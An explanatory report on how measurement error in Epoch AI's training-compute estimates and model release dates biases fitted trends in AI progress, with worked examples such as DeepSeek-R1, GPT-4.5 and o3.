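# Measurement error in AI training-compute and release-date data, and what it does to trend estimates

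## Fitting trends to AI data: the basic ideas

Measurement error is the difference between a recorded value and the true value. It matters for the study of AI progress because many estimates of how fast AI is advancing come from fitting lines to models' release dates and training compute, the amount of computation used to train them. Many developers do not publish training compute, so analysts estimate it, and the worst estimates are only accurate to within a factor of about thirty in either direction. Release dates are easier to find but also contain errors. How much an error distorts a fitted line depends on its size, its kind, and which axis of the graph it is on.

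### Training compute and the main database

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The main source of figures is the AI models database run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the growth of AI. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a model's total includes the training of any earlier model it was built on, while later fine-tuning goes into a separate column.

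The database began as the data behind *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), a report that fitted trends to 121 milestone systems. By 24 November 2026 it held more than 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Staff find new entries in academic papers, press releases and news reports, and an automated search looks for more releases each week. Epoch AI aims to cover models that advanced the state of the art, received more than 1,000 citations or were very widely used, so the database is not a random sample of all AI models. Graphs of compute also leave out any model whose compute nobody can estimate. Each record has a confidence label, which shows how uncertain its figures are.

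### The logarithmic scale

The figures span an enormous range. Training the original Transformer of 2017, the design from which today's language models descend, took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, according to a worked example in Epoch AI's guide. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts GPT-3, released in 2020, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. On a graph with a linear scale, if Grok 4 were plotted at a height of one metre, GPT-4 would be at four centimetres and GPT-3 at less than a millimetre.

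Analysts plot the base-10 logarithm of compute. One unit on this scale is an order of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of ten. Equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴ is as long as the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year appears as a straight line, instead of curving steeply upward as it would on an ordinary graph.

The slope of that line is in OOM per year, and raising ten to the power of the slope gives the yearly multiple. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models, meaning the top five by compute, has grown by 0.7 OOM per year since 2020. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, compute has grown about fivefold each year. A doubling is 0.301 OOM, so at this rate it takes 0.301 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Small differences in slope compound. After five years, a line at 0.6 OOM per year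 (about 4× per year) falls half an OOM behind one at 0.7, a factor of about three in compute.

The logarithmic scale also affects how errors average. If an analyst's guess is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the error in the base-10 logarithm is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it averages to zero. In raw FLOP the errors would not average to zero, because the overestimates are so much larger. Below, "average to zero" always refers to errors on the logarithmic scale.

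### Least squares

Real models do not lie exactly on a line. One laboratory trains a model far larger than the trend would suggest, another a far smaller one, and the records contain mistakes. Least squares is the standard rule for choosing a single line through such a cloud of points. For any candidate line, measure the vertical distance from each point to the line, square the distances and add them up; the least-squares line is the one with the smallest total. Its slope is

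b = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the horizontal and vertical positions of model i, x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, and Σ means "add up over all models". The top of the fraction is large when the two variables rise together. The bottom measures how widely the points spread along the horizontal axis.

The rule uses only vertical distances, so using it means assuming that a point misses the line because its vertical value is unusual or wrongly measured, never because its horizontal value is wrong. That is often a fair assumption for a graph of compute against date, since a release date may be off by weeks while a compute estimate may be off by a factor of ten. But a graph of capability against compute puts the badly measured compute estimates on the horizontal axis, where the rule treats them as exact.

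### Three regressions

A regression is a fit of this kind, and three of them recur in research on AI progress. The simplest is compute on date:

log₁₀(compute) = a + g × date

The slope g is the growth rate of training compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* used this fit to show that compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before the rise of deep learning and every 4 to 9 months afterwards. Forecasters extend the line to predict future compute. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI recommended growth of 4–5× a year as the baseline forecast, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

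Regulators also need the trend line because some of their rules take effect at a fixed amount of compute. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". How many models will cross such a threshold, and when, depends on the growth rate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolated current trends to a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and warned that governments which underestimate the number may not build enough capacity to apply their own rules. Uncertainty about the growth rate quickly widens the range of such forecasts. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year for growth in the training compute of frontier language models. Over four years, those rates compound to a 256-fold and a 1,296-fold increase.

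A growth rate for compute says nothing about what the compute buys. For that, analysts fit capability on compute:

capability = a + k × log₁₀(compute)

Here k is the gain in capability from a tenfold increase in compute. Capability is harder to measure than a release date, because individual tests soon become too easy for new models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability number per model. They gave each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, choosing the values that best reproduced the scores. On their scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They estimated the slope of capability against log compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the algorithms and data stayed the same and mainly the compute varied. Converted to base-10 logarithms, their average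 is about 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Forecasters use k to estimate how far capabilities would rise if developers kept scaling. The European threshold also depends on k implicitly, because presuming high-impact capabilities from a count of operations makes sense only if compute predicts capability.

It does so imperfectly, because developers also learn to get more from the same number of operations. The remaining regression, capability on compute and date together, is an attempt to separate the two sources of progress:

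capability = a + k × log₁₀(compute) + m × date

The coefficient m is the yearly gain in capability at a fixed amount of compute. Dividing m by k converts that gain into OOMs of compute saved. The training compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor of 10^(m/k) each year. Researchers call this yearly fall algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues found a gain of 0.297 units a year at fixed compute among models at the frontier of capability. Dividing by a k of 0.39 gives about 0.77 OOM, or roughly 6× a year. Across the Llama families, the result ranged from 1× to 50×, largely because the estimates of k differed so much.

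The effects of compute and date are hard to separate because the newest models are usually also the largest, so the data contain few cases in which one changed and the other did not. Ho and colleagues therefore avoided a single joint fit. They fixed k within the families first and only then looked at change over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead measured capability by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It estimated about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval that works out at roughly 2× to 37×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a more basic doubt, that much of the progress credited to the passage of time may come from growing compute, since some innovations help only at large scale.

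A forecaster needs the split to predict what would happen if spending on compute slowed down. A regulator needs it to estimate how fast a fixed threshold goes out of date. If algorithms become 6× more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ a year from now, well below the EU threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements.

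### Classical, Berkson and systematic error

Much of the practical work on measurement error in regression comes from medicine and epidemiology, where researchers relate an illness to an exposure they can measure only roughly. Many researchers in these fields still ignore the problem. Wu, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, counted about 2,000 recent papers with some risk analysis of environmental exposures. Of these, 39 mentioned measurement error or uncertainty in the exposure, and 15 assessed its effect.

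Classical error is random error that is added to the true value and unrelated to it. *Random measurement error* (Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues, 2018) uses blood pressure as an example. A nurse in a hurry takes one reading instead of two, or the cuff is slightly inaccurate, and the reading comes out a little high or a little low. Over many patients the average is right, but the readings are more spread out than the true pressures because the errors add to the real differences between patients. An analyst who estimates each model's compute separately, from scattered clues, makes errors of roughly this type.

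With Berkson error, by contrast, the true value equals the recorded value plus an error. Wu and colleagues give the example of a study in which researchers assign one air-quality station's reading to every participant. People who live beside a main road breathe worse air than the station records, and people beside a park breathe better air, so the true values scatter around the recorded one and are more spread out than the recorded values. The same kind of error can arise in AI data when analysts apply a standard assumption to many models. For example, chips in large training runs typically reach 30–50% of their peak speed, according to Epoch AI, and an analyst who does not know the figure for a particular run may enter a typical one.

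The two kinds of random error affect a slope differently. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* uses the example of a nuclear accident that contaminates several islands. If researchers assign every inhabitant the average dose for their island, a linear fit of illness on dose has the right slope on average. If they instead measure each person with an imprecise meter, whose errors are classical, the slope comes out too shallow. Both methods reduce statistical power, the ability to detect a relation that exists.

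Systematic error pushes many records in the same direction, so collecting more records with the same error does not average it out. If every compute figure in the database were twice the true value, the fitted trend line would sit 0.3 OOM too high, but its slope would not change. A count of models above 10²⁵ FLOP would still be wrong. An error that changes over time can also distort the slope. If analysts overestimated compute only for recent models, compute would seem to grow faster than it did.

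### Why errors that average to zero may not cancel

With enough models, random overestimates and underestimates cancel in an average, so only the systematic errors need attention. Whether random errors also cancel in a fitted slope depends on which axis they are on, as four invented models show (own calculation, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic).

| Model | Release | True compute (FLOP) | Recorded compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
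|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2022 | 10²³ | 10²² | 10 |
| B | January 2022 | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10 |
| C | January 2024 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 30 |
| D | January 2024 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 30 |

Two of the records are ten times too low and two are ten times too high, so the errors average zero on a log scale. In the regression of compute on date, they leave the average at 10²³ for 2022 and 10²⁵ for 2024, so the slope is 1 OOM per year with either column. In the regression of capability on compute, the slope falls from 10 points per OOM with the true figures to 5 with the recorded ones, because compute is now on the horizontal axis and the errors spread the points out along it.

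More data of the same quality would not correct the estimate. A thousand copies of these four models would give the same wrong slope, 5 points per OOM, with a narrower margin of error. *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias* (Hutcheon, Chiolero and Hanley, 2010) makes this point about medical studies.

When a regression has two explanatory variables, it is hard to predict even the direction of the bias that measurement error causes. Brakenhoff and colleagues took the records of 7,395 patients with vascular disease, treated them as exact, and added simulated random errors. Errors in systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) weakened its estimated link with heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, as expected. But when they added errors only to another variable in the regression, a comparison of blood pressure at the ankle and the arm, the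 estimated link between systolic pressure and these cardiovascular events became too strong. Likewise, in the regression of capability on compute and date, errors in compute can distort the estimated effect of date even if every date is correct.

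## How training compute is estimated, and how large the errors are

Epoch AI has a training-compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%. Developers reported some of these figures. Analysts estimate the rest from public information about the chips and how long they ran, the size of the model and its training data, or, when there is nothing better, the model's test scores. Each method requires different guesses, which determine whether the errors are random, shared by many models or all in one direction.

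### Figures from the developer

In the simplest case, the developer publishes a number and Epoch AI copies it. Inflection AI, for example, published a figure of 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2. This leaves little room for error, and much of the error comes from units. Some developers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch AI and the chip makers count two. An analyst who overlooks this always underestimates compute by half, or 0.3 OOM. Other developers report in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Rounding this to 10²⁰, a common shortcut, adds 16%.

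Developers sometimes describe a model's training compute relative to another company's model. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, a figure OpenAI has never published. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴. It recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ instead, reasoning that Inflection-2.5 was newer and better than Inflection-2 and had used at least as much compute. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 also starts from one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier and smaller Anthropic model. Estimates linked in this way share errors, so if the first is too high, the others probably are too.

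### Chips, time and utilization

When the developer describes its hardware, the estimate is a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. It is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how the guesses enter. OpenAI wrote that one of the larger versions, iGPT-L, took "roughly 2500 V100-days", meaning 2,500 days of work by one NVIDIA V100 chip, but gave neither the utilization nor the number format. The format matters because chips run faster with shorter, less precise numbers. In Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the analysts assumed the 16-bit format FP16, because a large company training a large model in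 2020 had good reason to use it. The V100's peak in that format is 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second. They chose a utilization of 30%, the low end of their usual range, because the chip's matrix-multiplication circuits reach full speed only if the network's dimensions suit them. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the estimate is

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The next table shows the effect of varying both guesses (own calculation). It includes the 32-bit format FP32, in which the V100's peak is about 15.7 × 10¹² FLOP per second.

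| Utilization | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 30% | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 1.0 × 10²¹ |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²¹ |

Raising the assumed utilization from 30% to 50% raises the estimate by a factor of 1.7. Assuming FP32 lowers it by a factor of eight. The imprecision of "roughly" matters much less, since a 10% error in the chip-days changes the estimate by only 0.04 OOM. OpenAI is unlikely to have used FP32 in 2020, but it is harder to tell whether a university group did. When Epoch AI asked a few doctoral students, most had not tried to optimize their training runs.

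Rules for filling such gaps produce shared errors. Epoch AI's default is FP32 for work before 2019 and a faster 16-bit format for later large models from companies. Any errors from this rule go in the same direction for every model in the group. If the developer did not name the chip, the analysts used the average peak speed of chips in papers from the same year, calculated from 35 publications. The true speeds scatter around that average, so this is mostly Berkson error. But the averages are rough, and the FP16 average jumps from 1.1 × 10¹⁴ in 2018 to 4.2 × 10¹⁴ in 2019. Two identical models published in December 2018 and January 2019 could therefore receive estimates that differ almost fourfold solely because of their dates.

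Utilization estimates have the same mixture of errors. Epoch AI collected reports of about 25% for GPT-3, 43–52% for a team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Using a default of 30% or 40% gives Berkson error only while that value remains typical. If utilization rises and the default stays fixed, compute estimates for recent models will be too low.

Utilization has not risen everywhere. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2.66 million hours of chip time, and Epoch AI calculated a utilization of only about 23%. An analyst who knew the chip time and the 8-bit number format but assumed 40% utilization would have estimated 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.7 times too high (own calculation). Also assuming a 16-bit format, which has half the peak speed, would have given 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the true figure of about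 3.3 × 10²⁴, because the two errors nearly cancel.

For most closed models, even the number of chips is a guess. Some estimates start instead from the cost of the training run and divide it by the hourly price of a chip to get chip-hours. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". From this, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and recorded 3.4 × 10²⁵, near the middle on a logarithmic scale.

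For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used satellite images of a data centre, among other evidence, to estimate 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The ends of each range are its 10th and 90th percentiles. Multiplying the two low values and then the two high ones gives 3.6 million and 16.5 million chip-days, a 4.6-fold range. That is too wide for the same level of confidence, because both guesses are unlikely to be far too low or far too high at once. The usual rule for a product of independent factors, which *Hugging Carbon* (2026) applies to the carbon emissions of AI training, is to square the relative errors, add them and take the square root. The rule is an approximation for small errors. For errors of several-fold it works better on logarithms, where multiplication becomes addition and the variances add exactly:

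σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of compute, and σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the corresponding values for its factors. The range for GPT-4.5's chip count spans 0.40 OOM and the range for its duration 0.26. Together they span √(0.40² + 0.26²) = 0.48 OOM, or a factor of three (own calculation, assuming normal errors on the logarithmic scale). Most of this uncertainty comes from the chip count, so learning the exact duration would narrow the span only from 0.48 to 0.40 OOM.

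### Counting operations

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because counting needs no guess about utilization. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter in the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many: one set of operations finds how the error depends on the parameters, and another carries the error back to the previous layer. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

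training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The token count includes every pass the model makes through its training data. Meta's Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and made one pass over 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI used the chip time Meta published and an assumed utilization of 40% to get 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 8% lower.

Epoch AI could apply both methods to only a few models, and for those the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7, or 0.23 orders of magnitude. The two methods share few inputs, so this agreement is good evidence that neither has a large bias. It is little evidence of how accurate the estimates are for models whose developers publish less, because the inputs to those estimates are guesses.

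Some counting mistakes consistently make estimates too low. One is to assume a single pass over the data when there were several, and Epoch AI has the number of passes for only 22% of its models. The six-per-parameter rule also gives too low a figure for networks that use each parameter many times, such as the convolutional networks common in image recognition. It also leaves out some of the arithmetic for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. That arithmetic grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI calculated that attention takes about as much arithmetic as the parameters do once the preceding text reaches 5,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V3, or about 50,000 in Llama 3 70B.

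Mixture-of-experts models can cause a much larger error in the opposite direction. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if only the active parameters are counted. Counting all 671 billion gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP (own calculation), which is 18 times too high and would put the model above the European threshold of 10²⁵. It is well known that only active parameters should be counted, but an analyst can do this only if the developer discloses how many there are.

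### Inference from benchmark scores

Some developers disclose neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it. Larger training runs tend to produce better benchmark scores, so analysts can estimate compute from the scores. Epoch AI uses models whose compute is known to fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. If a model of unknown compute scores 70% on a benchmark, its estimated compute is the amount at which that benchmark's curve reaches 70%. In its search for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI took the median of the estimates from all available benchmarks.

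This procedure assumes that the unknown model turns compute into scores about as efficiently as the known ones. Newer models are usually more efficient, so the curve assigns them more compute than they used. To limit the problem, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models, because the result would probably have been too high. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do extra computation while answering, which raises their scores without further training.

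Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models of known compute and estimating their compute as if it were unknown. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven published estimates were too high. The method put DeepSeek-V2, an efficient mixture-of-experts model, at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ instead of 7.9 × 10²⁴, which wrongly placed the model above the European threshold. These models had published details, and the method may do worse on the closed models for which analysts need it.

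An estimate based on benchmark scores can also be too low, as appears to be the case for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list of large models uses benchmark scores to put its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The midpoints of the later ranges for its number of chips and training time, with 40% utilization and an H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, give roughly 2.7 × 10²⁶, about four times as much (own calculation). Even the low ends of both ranges, with 30% utilization, give 9.3 × 10²⁵. The hardware figures are uncertain too, but Epoch AI considered its evidence about the cluster and training time better than its evidence about the total FLOP.

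Epoch AI warns analysts to exclude compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores when they study how those scores depend on compute. The database records the estimation method, so analysts can filter these estimates out. Including them would be circular, because each compute figure was chosen to put the model near the fitted curve. They make the relation look tighter without adding evidence. They can also hide algorithmic progress, because the procedure attributes score gains from better algorithms to compute the developer never used.

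Video models have no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's Sora was probably trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP because viewers preferred it to Meta's Movie Gen, which used just under that amount, and because OpenAI had more computing resources than Meta.

### What the total leaves out

Even an accurate count of training compute depends on which operations are included. Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge collection of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, reason and behave acceptably. Epoch AI keeps fine-tuning separate in its estimation guide but defines the total as pre-training plus fine-tuning in its list of fields.

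Until about September 2024, most language models took around 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, according to a September 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, so leaving out post-training lowered the total by about 1%. Developers then began to expand post-training through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the approaches that score well. If the two stages took equal amounts of compute, leaving one out would halve the total. Counting only pre-training can also distort growth rates if its share of the total is shrinking.

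Other omissions involve computation on a different model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Training the student may take little compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. But training the teacher also takes compute, as does running it to produce the student's examples. Developers also train models on text that other models have written. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, a large share for the field. Reinforcement learning may also require compute to train and run a separate reward model that grades the answers.

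Epoch AI's estimates of training compute include pre-training and post-training but exclude ancillary uses such as generating synthetic data, according to an article it wrote with writers from Google DeepMind. These exclusions always make the figure too low as a measure of the computation behind a model's abilities, but they matter less when measuring the size of a single training run. The total also excludes failed runs and preliminary experiments, which is why Epoch AI could conclude that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but more to develop.

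Analysts who prefer another definition may be able to calculate their own total. DataHub's copy of the database, updated in March 2026, has separate columns for post-training compute and, only in its table of frontier models, for the compute behind distillation or synthetic data.

### An estimate that a later disclosure tested

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, is one of the few models for which an estimate of reinforcement learning compute can be checked. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and at first did not say how much the extra training had cost. Epoch AI estimated the reinforcement learning compute for R1-Zero, an intermediate version. It inferred about 8,000 training steps and an average answer of 4,000 tokens from graphs in DeepSeek's paper, and took 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question from DeepSeek's earlier work. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token,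 this gave about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI also estimated that all the training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. Its analyst considered the number of questions and answers the largest uncertainty, and warned that the result could easily be too high by a factor of two.

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave the missing numbers. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step, 16 answers per question and 10,400 steps. That makes about 5.3 million answers, whereas the estimate had assumed 524 million. The estimated number of operations was therefore about 100 times too high if the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as assumed, or about 40 times too high if they averaged 10,000 (own calculation).

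The cost estimate was much closer. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The estimate of $1 million was therefore 3.4 times too high. An error in chip utilization had offset most of the first error. Epoch AI had assumed a utilization of 23%, about the same as in pre-training, and had dismissed 5% as unrealistically low. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the R1-Zero run used 512 chips for about 198 hours. Given the number of answers, that implies a utilization of 1–3% (own calculation, assuming average answers of 4,000 to 10,000 tokens).

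The mistake raised the estimate of R1's total compute by only 18%, or 0.07 OOM, because it added 6 × 10²³ FLOP to the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pre-train V3. But the later Epoch AI article seems to have reused the reinforcement learning estimate. It put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at one-fifth of the base model's pre-training compute, which matches the original estimate. The disclosed numbers give a share below 1%. If a model had spent half its compute on reinforcement learning, the same mistake would have made up most of its estimated total.

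### Confidence labels

Epoch AI's three main confidence labels each correspond to a 90% interval, which should contain about nine in ten true values. To use the labels in a regression, an analyst has to convert them to standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of zero, so the standard deviation is half the interval's width on that scale divided by 1.645 (own calculation).

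| Label | 90% interval | On the log scale | Standard deviation | About two-thirds of true values within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within about 3× | ±0.5 OOM | 0.30 OOM | 2× |
| Likely | within 10× | ±1 OOM | 0.61 OOM | 4× |
| Speculative | within about 31× | ±1.5 OOM | 0.91 OOM | 8× |

A Speculative record of 10²⁵ FLOP has a 90% interval from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶. On a log scale, its standard deviation is three times that of a Confident record, so it contributes nine times as much error variance.

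An estimate that needs only a guess about utilization still counts as Confident. MedBERT, a medical language model, is an example of a Likely record. Its developers trained it on one V100 for a week but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's matrix circuits, and these missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI's example of a Speculative record is GPT-4, for which it relied on secondhand reports about the hardware and training duration. Epoch AI notes that other Speculative records come from leaks or from vague statements by developers, such as that training took "months".

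The label applies to the most uncertain of three recorded values: training compute, number of parameters and training dataset size. If a developer published its exact compute but an analyst had to guess the dataset size to within a factor of ten, the record would be labelled Likely. For such records, the conversion overstates the error in compute. They should be a minority, because compute is typically the most uncertain of the three values, according to Epoch AI.

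The three labels are also coarse. "Confident" covers both numbers copied from a paper and estimates that use a guessed utilization. Even the estimates with a guessed utilization can be well within the interval, since a utilization between 30% and 50% adds only about ±0.11 OOM around the middle of that range. The standard deviation of 0.30 OOM is therefore probably too large for many Confident records. For benchmark-based estimates, the seven published tests have a root-mean-square error of 0.36 OOM (own calculation), which is between the standard deviations for Confident and Likely. There is much less evidence about whether the Speculative intervals are wide enough.

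The labels have also changed over time. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that they were defined as 90% intervals in June 2024, so the conversion may not suit older copies of the data. The changelog covers revisions to the documentation, not to individual estimates, and doesn't measure how much Epoch AI's figures typically change when new information appears.

Among the largest models, uncertainty about training compute varies between developers. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from about mid-2025, uses similar grades, with 9 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative (own count). The grades involve judgement, since GPT-4 is low-precision here and Speculative in the documentation. Nineteen of the models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none of those has a high-precision estimate. Three of the ten that these companies released before 2025 are speculative,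 compared with seven of the nine from 2025. Most of the speculative entries give no number and record only a judgement that the model passed the threshold. The nine high-precision estimates are for models from other developers, including Meta, NVIDIA and xAI. An analyst who kept only the high-precision estimates would therefore lose every model on the list from three of the leading developers.

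## What a release date records, and how it can be wrong

Epoch AI's database has a date for all but 13 of its models. But developers release models in stages that can be months apart, and the recorded date may be the date of any stage. A fitted trend can change if the choice of stage varies between models, or if the time between stages changes over the years.

### The events behind the date

Training ends first, sometimes long before anyone outside the company hears of the model. The developer may then announce the model, publish a paper, give selected testers a preview, open it to all customers and, for an open-weight model, post the weights (the trained parameters) for download. The first benchmark scores may come out with the announcement or months after the release. Some models never get a release date, because companies can use a model internally for its whole lifetime, as *Internal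 Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, recommends tracking announcement, hosted access, release of the weights and actual deployment separately. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model eleven days after customers gained hosted access. Availability also depends on the country. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Some of these releases reached the EU and UK late or not at all.

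Epoch AI defines the "Publication date" column in its database as the date of publication, announcement or release, without a rule for choosing among them. Its comparison of open and closed models comes with a table that also gives a release date for each version of a model. The two dates agree for most recent models, but for some models they are far apart (gaps are own calculation).

| Version | Publication date | Version release date | Gap |
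|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, first version | 10 October 2023 | 27 September 2023 | −13 days |
| Falcon-40B | 15 March 2023 | 25 May 2023 | 71 days |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Grok-3 mini | 19 February 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 125 days |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 13 May 2024 | 20 November 2024 | 191 days |

The GPT-4o gap arises because later versions keep the original model's publication date. An analyst who pairs the November version's test scores with that date credits OpenAI with those scores six months too early.

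Other trend studies use other dates. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, plots its results against each model's release date rather than the date METR first scored it, which would add an irregular delay. According to the update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added o3 to the graph on the day of its release, but added Gemini 3 Pro 77 days after release. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks AI model prices and counts each model from the month it first appeared in archived price lists, so GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, enters in September.

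### Cases where the dates or the models differ

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In the system card, a safety document about the model, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, about seven months earlier. OpenAI also wrote that it had been "iteratively improving the model" since then, so the August date probably marks the end of pre-training, which used most of the compute, rather than the completion of the model that customers received.

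The name o3 covers two different models. OpenAI presented the first in December 2024, and the nonprofit ARC Prize tested it on its reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 75.7% on a limited budget and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI released the second in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. The new model could process images, was tuned for chat and other products, and used less computation to answer. It scored 53% at its medium setting, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Part of the difference may come from the earlier model's training on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

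Epoch AI's table gives the date of the December announcement as o3's publication date, although it lists the April version. This can have a large effect on a trend over short periods. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, o3 is 4.4 points above OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1. The two models are 15 days apart by publication date but 120 days apart by version release date, which makes the same gain look eight times slower (own calculation). The version release date is the right one here because the score is not from the December model.

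Some 2026 models were tested before their release. Epoch AI's table lists results for versions of GPT-5.5 labelled "pre-release" with the public release date of 23 April 2026. The developer could have changed the model between the test and that date. METR publishes a result only once the model is public. In May 2026, it added Anthropic's "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" to its graph, with a label that lets readers see that the result may not apply to later versions.

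The opposite mismatch occurs when researchers test a substitute for a model that is no longer available. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of the tasks models can complete without writing out their reasoning, used davinci-002 in place of GPT-3 and gpt-3.5-turbo in place of GPT-3.5, but listed the original models' release dates, May 2020 and March 2022. If the substitutes are better than the originals, the early points on the graph are too high and progress since then looks too slow.

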